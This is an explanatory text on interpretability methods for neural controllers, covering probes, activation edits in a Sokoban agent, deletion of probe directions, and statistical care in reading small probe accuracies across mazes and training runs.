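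High probe accuracy is easy to achieve here because the instructions differ only in the object's name, and the probes read the average activation over the instruction's words. An untrained network would probably score well too. The probe results rule out the explanation that the network loses the name, but they cannot show that it matches the name to the right object in the image.

The instruction does affect how the policies move the robot. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object and from 98.0% to 11.7% on LIBERO-Goal. But the object's name seldom determines which object the robot picks up, so a claim that a controller "uses" a property has to specify which behaviour the property affects.

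*Encoded but Not in Control* also looked for the reason for the failure. By an attention-based measure, instruction words supplied 26–28% of the input to $\pi_{0.5}$'s movements on LIBERO and about 10% on the real robot. Fine-tuning made the activations vary more with the scene and less with the named object. The paper describes these findings without claiming that they cause the failure. Testing whether they do would require changing the activations.

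### Changing a plan in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues directly changed the activations of an agent trained to play Sokoban. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. It cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. It learned from 250 million steps of play and has no separate model for predicting what its moves will do. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers per grid square, and the agent updates this memory three times before each move.

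Bush and colleagues suspected that the agent plans by storing two facts about every square. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. They labeled each fact "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never" by watching the rest of the episode.

Their smallest linear probe, called 1×1, reads the 32 numbers for one square and has 160 weights. The 3×3 probe also reads the eight neighbouring squares and has 1,440 weights. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. Since most squares have the label "never", they scored the probes by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five labels. A label's F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The averages below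 come from their scores for each label.

| Probe and input | Agent's approach | Box push |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1, second memory layer | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 1×1, the board itself | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3×3, second memory layer | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 3×3, the board itself | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Reading neighbouring squares helps the probe on the board far more than the probe on the memory, and the same holds for 5×5 and 7×7 patches. The memory therefore seems to hold each square's part of the plan at that square. The agent does not seem to store a list of upcoming moves, because probes that read a whole layer to predict the move one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes on the board.

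High scores are still compatible with an agent that never consults such a map. Its route follows from the board and its habits, so a probe might predict the route from other features in the memory. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. Left alone, the agent takes the short one. They then edited the memory $g_{x,y}$ of chosen squares by adding the 1×1 probe's weight vector for a label $k$:

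$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

At every step, the researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent stepped onto it. In a second set of levels, they did the same for a box's route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added vectors of similar length from probes with random weights.

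| Memory layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, but their results varied widely. In the third layer, their success rates for the agent's route had a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points. With only five random probes, at least one must have succeeded in about 70% of the levels. A likely reason is that almost any large edit to the squares of the short route can disrupt whatever the agent stores there, leaving the long route as the only way to finish. The lead over the random vectors is thus a better measure of the plan's influence than the raw success rate, but five random vectors are too few to estimate that lead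 precisely. The 200 levels of each type are also only 25 designs in eight orientations, so they are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

Another experiment is harder to explain by disruption, because breaking a plan would rarely solve a puzzle. In 200 further levels, the agent always fails if it starts moving immediately, because it pushes a box into the entrance of a corridor it still needs. It solves most of these levels if it has to wait a few steps first, which gives its memory extra updates. Adding the probes' vectors let it solve levels without waiting. However, editing only the box's direction in the second layer worked no better than adding random vectors, even though box pushes were easiest to decode in that layer.

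Bush and colleagues also show that the decoded plan changes after an edit. The change is automatic at an edited square, because adding $w_k$ raises the probe's score for $k$. Only changes at unedited squares are evidence that the agent has replanned, and in their examples the new arrows continue along the long route.

### Why deleting one direction is not enough

Researchers often run the opposite experiment and delete what the probe found. If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the edited state is

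$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

Researchers who try to remove a property from a network usually take a large drop in performance to mean that the network needed the property, and no drop to mean that it did not. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the property is usually still there after the attempt.

Suppose two units of the maze agent's memory are both +1 when the goal is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, and the probe uses only the first. Deleting the probe's direction sets the first unit to zero, so the probe fails. The memory still contains the goal's side in the second unit, and a new probe fitted to the edited states scores 100%. The agent gets lost if its policy reads the first unit, but behaves as before if its policy reads the second instead.

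Deleting a probe's direction can leave enough information for a new probe to decode the label, even if the states hold no exact copy of what was deleted. The first probe's direction is a compromise between separating the labels and avoiding noise, so it rarely matches the full difference between the average "left" and "right" states. The rest of that difference remains after the deletion, and the new probe can use it.

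Jiang tested this on networks that track a running state, as a recurrent controller must, but do not control anything. The networks included transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba models, a newer recurrent design. The tasks were to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, the combined result of a series of permutations, or the current depth of nested brackets. After Jiang deleted one direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

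A more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection, deletes the probe's direction, fits a new probe to what remains, deletes that direction too, and continues until no linear probe beats chance. Jiang removed all these directions at once from the running network and measured the relative drop,

$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy after deletion}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{chance}},$$

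which is 1 when the network falls to chance. On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, deleting one direction cost between 0 and 4.9%. Deleting the whole subspace cost 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while random subspaces of the same dimension cost at most 3.9%. An appendix also lists single-direction drops of 19% and 32% for two of the odd-or-even models, so the contrast may depend on the layer or the protocol.

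On bracket depth, the method reached its limit of 100 directions out of 128 before the probes fell to chance. Deleting 100 random directions also caused a loss of 31–64%. Deleting only 32 directions gave a clearer comparison for the transformer than for the LSTM. The transformer lost 83%, compared with 4% for a random subspace, while the LSTM lost 57%, compared with 28%.

Refitting the probe changes what each result means.

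| | Behaviour unchanged | Behaviour worse than after a random deletion of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe still succeeds | No evidence about need, because the property is still there | The controller relied on the deleted directions, which may hold one copy of the property |
| Refitted probe at chance | The controller did not need the property at this layer in a form the probe can decode | The controller needed something in the deleted subspace, possibly the property |

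The last entry includes the word "possibly" because a large subspace can contain other information too. *Decodability is Not Causality* states that the deletion should remove the target property completely and leave everything else intact. Refitting the probe after the deletion checks the first condition, and probes for unrelated properties can help check the second.

Standardising the hidden units can also mislead. To apply the probe's direction to the original activations, the researcher divides each weight by that unit's standard deviation, so units that barely vary get large weights. In a pretrained Mamba model on the odd-or-even task, the activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one. Deleting it reduced performance by 0.02%, but deleting up to 256 directions reduced performance by 89%.

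### Controls for an intervention

Suppose the maze researcher adds the probe's vector $w$ for "the goal is left" to the hidden state as the agent approaches a junction, and the agent turns left more often. She needs to know whether adding any vector of the same length would have had the same effect. To test this, she can draw a random vector $v$ and multiply it by $\lVert w \rVert / \lVert v \rVert$ so that its length matches that of $w$.

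A random vector of equal length may still not be a fair comparison. If the hidden states vary mainly along 20 of 256 directions, a random vector has on average only 8% of its squared length in those 20. For deletions, Jiang therefore also used random directions along which the states vary as much as along the probe's direction, to within 20%. Deleting these never caused a relative drop of more than 0.4%. The researcher can also compare the probe's direction with that of a probe for another property, such as wall colour. With a few hundred random directions, the researcher can rank the real effect among theirs and compute a p-value with the same formula as for shuffled labels.

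The researcher should choose the push's strength, its layer and the steps at which she applies it using one set of mazes, then report the result in others that supplied no training data for the probe. Bush and colleagues used a strength of 1 for their main results and found in a later sweep that both weaker and stronger pushes could fail.

She should also measure behaviour that the push shouldn't affect, such as how often the agent hits a wall or whether it finishes mazes with only one route. If collisions double, the push may simply have damaged the controller.

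Even when the effect is selective, the vector might feed directly into the score for turning left without representing the goal. The researcher can test for this at a junction where the route to a goal on the left begins with a right turn. The agent will turn right if it uses the vector as information about the goal, and left if the vector only triggers left turns.

### When an intervention changes nothing

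Redundant storage can hide a property's influence from every small intervention. Suppose the agent turns left when

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}(u_1 + u_2)$$

is positive, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two copies of the goal's side. Deleting either copy halves $z$ but leaves its sign, so the agent makes the same turn. Deleting both removes the information completely. A researcher who tests the units one at a time gets two null results for a property that decides every turn.

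A controller can restore information that an experimenter deletes from its internal state. If the goal is in view, the next observation puts the goal's position back into memory, and an earlier layer may supply it again within the same step. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the deletion at every step and check that it worked by fitting a new probe to states recorded while the deletion is running. The test also has to use situations where the goal's position affects what the agent should do. In a corridor, the agent goes straight ahead whichever side the goal is on, so its behavior wouldn't show whether it uses that information.

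A property can remain in a network even after a refitted probe falls to chance. In one of Jiang's Mamba networks, deleting 23 directions from the last of four layers reduced a new linear probe's accuracy to 51.4% on the odd-or-even task, where chance is 50%, yet the network solved the task as well as before. The network produces its answer from that layer, so the answer must have survived in a form the linear probe missed, though a larger probe might have found it.

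A null result is more convincing if the same procedure has detected a known effect. In the T-maze where a coloured light shows which arm holds the goal, an agent that nearly always succeeds must use that cue. If deleting the cue from its memory cuts success to 50%, the method works on this agent. If deleting wall colour from the same layer then leaves the agent's choices unchanged, and neither a linear probe nor an MLP can recover wall colour afterwards, the researcher has good evidence that the agent does not need wall colour at that layer to choose an arm.

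## How to read a small effect

A probe that scores 95% in new mazes has almost certainly detected a real signal, even if that signal is only a nuisance variable. A score a few points above chance is harder to interpret, because luck, selection or a trivial cue could each explain the entire difference.

In an invented example, a simulator places the goal on the left or right at random at each reset, equally often in every maze. A researcher records 50 episodes of 40 steps in each of 20 mazes and trains a linear probe to read the goal's side from the controller's hidden state. She holds out one maze at a time, and the probe averages 54% accuracy on the held-out mazes.

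### One score, three standard errors

Whether 54% differs from 50% depends on what she counts as one observation.

| Unit | Number of units | Standard error | Test against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 40,000 | 0.25 points | z = 16 |
| Episode | 1,000 | 1.6 points | z = 2.5, p = 0.01 |
| Maze | 20 | 2.0 points | t = 2.0, p = 0.06 |

The figure for steps, $\sqrt{0.25/40{,}000}$, greatly overstates the effective sample size because it treats the 40 steps of an episode as independent. For episodes, she assumes the extreme case, in which the probe gets each episode entirely right or entirely wrong, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/1{,}000}$. For mazes, she computes the accuracy in each of the 20. These accuracies have a standard deviation of 9 points, which gives a standard error of $9/\sqrt{20}$ and a 95% confidence interval from 49.8% to 58.2%.

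Whether to count episodes or mazes depends on the claim. Counting episodes treats the 20 mazes as fixed, so it can support the claim that the hidden state is related to the goal's side in these mazes. To claim that the probe beats chance in mazes of this kind, the researcher has to count mazes, and then the evidence is borderline. The probe's accuracy would typically be above 50% in about 13 of the 20 mazes, and 20 fair coin tosses give at least 13 heads 13% of the time.

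These p-values are two-sided, but the permutation test for shuffled labels is one-sided because it counts only scores at or above the real one. A one-sided test over mazes would give 0.03. She should choose a one-sided or two-sided test before she sees the score, or she will be tempted to pick whichever gives a p-value below 0.05.

Changing the unit of analysis can also change which of two models looks better. When Zare combined the outputs for short EEG segments into one prediction per participant, two models for telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people swapped ranks.

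All three standard errors describe a single trained controller. A claim about a training method needs several training runs, as *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found with a language model that decides whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. The paper measured how much the content of the model's written reasoning affected its decision by taking the share of decisions that changed when neutral filler replaced the reasoning and subtracting the share that changed when the reasoning was cut off halfway. Three reinforcement-learning runs with the same reward but different random seeds gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each significant when tested over individual decisions. Treated as three observations of the training method, they average 0.029 with a standard error of 0.053.

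### Folds that share training data

Even the interval over mazes is approximate. Any two of the 20 probes have 18 training mazes in common, so their scores may be correlated. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the score in one held-out maze and $\gamma$ the covariance between the scores in two. With $N$ mazes, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\gamma.$$

The usual estimate divides the observed variance of the scores by $N$. On average this gives $(\sigma^2 - \gamma)/N$, which is too small by exactly $\gamma$. A correlation of 0.05 between mazes would raise the true standard error from 2.0 points to 2.9 and reduce $t$ to 1.4.

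The researcher can't correct for the covariances between her 20 scores using those scores alone. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of a cross-validation average is unbiased for every kind of data. One run of cross-validation yields only one average, which doesn't show how much that average would vary. Splitting the same data again doesn't help, because the new average is not independent of the old one. In simulations with outliers, Bengio and Grandvalet found that ignoring the covariances could make the error in the variance estimate as large as the variance itself.

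*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) notes that most studies run cross-validation only once. It instead repeats the whole procedure independently, which makes the variance of the averages easy to estimate. With a maze generator, the researcher could do this by producing several fresh sets of 20 mazes.

Leave-one-out is still a sound way to obtain the score. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) prove in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that it has the smallest variance of any K-fold scheme under reasonable conditions. They also show that the average is approximately normal in large samples, but 20 mazes is not a large sample, and an interval still needs a good estimate of the variance.

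A simpler solution is to train one probe on one set of mazes and test it on 20 others. Once the probe is fixed, its scores in independently generated mazes are independent, so the ordinary confidence interval applies. The interval describes only that probe, not the average probe that might have been trained. This is enough for a claim about the representation, since a single probe that works in new mazes shows that the representation contains the information.

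### The best of 36 attempts

Suppose the researcher had tried three kinds of probe on each of twelve layers and reported the best of the 36 combinations. If no combination carried any information and the scores were independent, each with a standard error of 2.0 points, the best score would average about 54%. At least one would reach 54% about 57% of the time. That would still happen about 19% of the time with the smaller standard error for episodes.

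Neighbouring layers usually give similar scores, so 36 combinations may offer no more chances of a high score by luck than ten independent ones would. In that case, the best score would average about 53% by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which would require a p-value below $0.05/36$, or about 0.0014, doesn't account for this similarity, but a maximum-score permutation test does.

1. She permutes the episode labels within each maze.
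2. She refits all 36 combinations to the permuted labels, using the same permutation for each, and computes their held-out scores.
3. She keeps only the highest of the 36 scores.
4. She repeats this many times and compares her real best score with the shuffled best scores, using the same formula as for a single probe.

Each shuffled run applies the same permutation to every combination, so the scores of similar layers are correlated, as they are in the real run. If all 36 combinations were identical, the test would add no penalty for testing multiple combinations.

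This test applies only to the 20 mazes in the study. For a claim about new mazes, she can subtract the 50% chance level from each maze's 36 scores, reverse the sign of all 36 together with probability one half for each maze, average over mazes and again keep the maximum. The method assumes that an uninformative probe is equally likely to score a given amount above or below chance in a maze. It also treats mazes as independent, so it works best with probes trained on separate mazes.

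*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that uncorrected tests can produce statistically significant correlations even in an untrained network. The paper reports tests for correlations between the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences and the principal components of each layer in a BERT with random weights. Some combinations of layer and component had p-values below 0.05. According to the paper, these correlations would probably not survive a correction for the number of tests.

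Nested selection is another way to avoid the problem. The researcher chooses the layer and the kind of probe, along with the other settings, in the inner rotation of leave-one-environment-out testing, which here takes 13,700 fits. The choice can no longer inflate the score, but the chosen layer may differ between mazes. The average score therefore describes the selection procedure and cannot identify a best layer.

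### Nested selection and text-only baselines in practice

Mendi and Bent probed Qwen3-8B to predict whether it would speak or stay silent. They used nested selection, choosing the layer within the training data, along with several other controls. Before the model began to reason, the probe's AUROC was 0.664, or 0.16 above chance, which could suggest that the model had already partly decided.

A classifier trained on word frequencies in the input text, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.631. The remaining difference of 0.033 is smaller than the standard deviation of either score across random splits (0.034 and 0.053). Dividing these standard deviations by the square root of the number of splits would not give valid standard errors, because the splits reuse the same examples. For a maze controller, the equivalent baseline is a probe trained on the raw observations.

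Most examples that called for speaking came from reconstructed scenarios, while many of those that called for silence came from ordinary background dialogue, so a probe could score well by telling the two sources apart. Mendi and Bent therefore also repeated the analysis within one family of scenarios at a time, and the score before reasoning fell close to the text baseline. But a modest signal beyond the text remained on complete conversations, so their result for the shorter contexts does not hold everywhere.

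Nominal chance can be a misleading baseline. In the same study, another probe predicted which of five kinds of help a conversation needed, with a balanced accuracy of 0.506 before reasoning. Nominal chance is 0.20, but probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 0.29. With only about 40 examples of each kind, the best of several layers could plausibly score that high by luck. The real score is well above both baselines, but a score of 0.28 would have looked like a small effect if compared only with nominal chance, even though the shuffled-label probes scored slightly higher.

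### How much of the lead comes from training

If the same probe scores 53% on an untrained copy of the maze controller, training accounts for only one of the four points. The researcher should compute the difference between the two scores in each maze, because a maze that is easy for one network may be easy for the other. If those differences have a standard deviation of 6 points, their average has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the 95% interval for the contribution of training runs from −1.8 to 3.8 points.

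Comparing the trained and untrained scores requires a confidence interval for the difference between them. Finding that only the trained score differs significantly from 50% is not enough. If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, 54% is significantly different from 50% and 52.5% is not, even though the two scores differ by only 1.5 points.

Larger differences can be uncertain too. In Zare's seizure-detection task, the pretrained network REVE scored 5.38 AUROC points higher than a classifier using hand-designed features, on a scale where 100 is perfect. With 23 patients, the 95% interval ran from −0.36 to 11.22 points, so REVE may have a substantial advantage or none.

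### How many mazes are enough

Before collecting more data, the researcher can calculate how many mazes she needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points in a two-sided test at the 5% level, she needs roughly

$$N = \left(\frac{2.80\, s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

mazes, where $s$ is the standard deviation between them. The constant 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% power. With $s = 9$ and $\delta = 4$, she needs about 40 mazes, or 42 if she allows for the wider tails of the t-distribution. Detecting 2 points takes about 160 mazes, and detecting 1 point about 635. Her 20 mazes gave her only a 47% chance of detecting 4 points.

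More episodes per maze would help up to a point. The 9-point spread comes partly from chance and partly from differences between mazes. If each episode is entirely right or entirely wrong, chance gives a maze's accuracy over 50 episodes a standard deviation of about 7.1 points. Since $9^2 - 7.1^2$ is about 31, the mazes themselves differ by about 5.6 points. With 200 episodes in each maze, the total spread would fall to 6.6 points, and about 21 mazes would be enough. With unlimited episodes, she would still need about 15 mazes.

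Low power also inflates the effects that reach significance. With 20 mazes and this spread, only scores of about 54.2% or more are significantly above chance. If the probe's true accuracy is 52%, about one study in six will reach that threshold, and each of those will report at least twice the true effect.

### Five explanations for a real 54%

If a larger study, with the layer and probe fixed in advance, confirms the score, the controller may encode the goal's side weakly, with a difference between "left" and "right" states that is small compared with the other variation. If the probe's output follows a bell curve for each side, 54% accuracy means that the centers of the two curves are only 0.2 standard deviations apart. With such a weak encoding, the probe should beat chance by a similar small margin in nearly every maze, and the margin should level off as the researcher adds training mazes.

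An average of 54% can also come from a strong code in a few environments, as when a probe scores 70% in four mazes and 50% in the other sixteen. The researcher can't identify such mazes from the highest scores alone, because with 50 episodes in each, the best of 20 mazes would reach about 63% by luck. She has to record new episodes in the high-scoring mazes and check whether the probe does equally well on those.

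Noisy labels shrink a score towards chance. If a random share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, a true accuracy of $a$ appears as

$$0.5 + (1 - 2\eta)(a - 0.5).$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a probe with a true accuracy of 55% scores 54%. For a probe with a true accuracy of 90% to score 54%, 45% of the labels would have to be wrong, so label noise is rarely the whole explanation for a score of 54% when a simulator supplies the labels. Noise matters more when people or another model assign them. The researcher can check a sample of labels by hand, or corrupt a known share of them and measure how quickly the score falls.

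A probe can miss most of a strong code if it is poorly matched to it. If the probe is too simple, an MLP should beat its own shuffled-label baseline by a wider margin in held-out mazes. Averaging over time can also hide a strong code. A probe that scores 50% for the first 32 steps of each episode and 70% for the last eight averages 54%, but plotting accuracy against time would show the change. Mendi and Bent found a sharp change in the AUROC of their decision probe, which stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the model's reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. By then, however, the probe may have been detecting a decision that the model had already written down.

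The last explanation is a nuisance variable, which can produce a small effect even if it correlates only weakly with the label. If the agent starts on the same side as the goal in 54% of episodes, a probe that detects only the starting side will score 54%. The researcher can fit a probe to the starting position alone, then compare "left" and "right" episodes that began in the same place. If the effect disappears in that comparison, the starting position explains it.

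The choice of which pairs of runs to compare can change an AUROC by far more than a few points. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks that a language-model agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that knows only each task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50 because it gives every run the same output. In the paper's larger data sets, more than 99.9% of the pairs behind the overall AUROC compared runs from different tasks or different models.

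### When a null result is evidence of absence

A score of 51% can mean that the probe finds almost nothing, or that the study was too small to tell. Failing to reject chance is consistent with both explanations, but an equivalence test distinguishes between them by checking whether the data exclude every effect large enough to matter.

The researcher chooses the smallest effect she would care about, say 5 points, and checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%. This amounts to a one-sided test at the 5% level against each limit. With 20 mazes and a standard deviation of 9 points, a score of 51% has an interval from 47.5% to 54.5%, which supports the claim that any effect is smaller than 5 points. With eight mazes, the interval would run from 45% to 57%, and an effect of 6 points would remain possible. Both intervals include an effect of 3 points, so neither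 study could rule one out.

She also needs a positive control, meaning a property known to be in the hidden states, such as the agent's last action. Detecting an easy property doesn't show that the probe would detect a faint one, so she can also plant a signal of known strength. She adds a small vector to the hidden states in "left" episodes, subtracts it in "right" episodes, and chooses its length so that a probe using the exact direction would be right 55% of the time. If her full procedure detects the planted signal in only 30% of trials, 51% accuracy on the real label is weak evidence that the hidden states lack that information.

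Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied most of these checks to their own null result. They tested whether linear probes on the early hidden states of two language models could distinguish failed from successful runs of the same task. Each model had attempted each of 500 programming tasks ten times. Averaged over layers and checkpoints, the within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. After a Holm correction for multiple tests, only one configuration of the first model remained significant, with an AUROC of 0.551, and none of the second model's did.

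A feature that encoded the outcome directly gave an AUROC of 1.000, while random noise and shuffled labels stayed near chance. The probes also decoded a run's length and the name of its software project from the hidden states almost perfectly. These controls show that the procedure worked, though the signals it detected are much easier to decode than a weak sign of failure.

To estimate how large an effect they could have missed, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues resampled tasks instead of single runs. For the second model, 142 tasks had usable runs of both kinds, and the standard error was 0.0193. Multiplying this by 2.80 gives 0.054, so they had an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.554. They conclude that values this high are ruled out but that 0.53 remains possible. "Ruled out" is a little strong, since a study with 80% power would miss an effect of that size one time in five. A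 confidence interval is a more direct check, and for a probe at the average of 0.513, the 95% interval would end at about 0.551, which supports nearly the same limit.

Whether that limit is low enough depends on the question. In simulated replays of the second model's runs, using a failure predictor to stop runs early saved effort only if its within-task AUROC was at least 0.84. With an upper limit near 0.55, these early probes are too weak for this use. The hidden states may still contain a slight trace of the coming failure, and because the probes were linear, a nonlinear trace could be stronger.

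### Whether small effects are worth reporting

A score of 54% is worth reporting, but it is too weak to support the claim that "the controller represents the goal's side". It corresponds to less than 0.005 bits of information about a label that contains 1 bit, and tiny flaws in the data can produce it.

A probe can average 54% accuracy even when the policy encodes the variable strongly in four mazes or at the end of each episode, and readers can't look for such a pattern if the result is never reported. Small studies are also more informative when combined. Four independent studies that each find 54% with a standard error of 2.0 points have a combined standard error of 1.0 and a 95% interval from about 52% to 56%. If only the significant studies are published, their average will exaggerate the effect because it leaves out equally careful null results.

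To judge the score, readers need the interval and its unit, the number of layers and probes tried, the scores of the shuffled and untrained baselines, and the results for each maze. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework for testing explanations, because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. The researcher can report her 54% as an exploratory result and a reason to run a larger test. For that test, she would fix the layer, the probe and the smallest effect of interest in advance, and record at least 42 new mazes. She should leave out the original 20, because she used their scores to choose the layer and probe.
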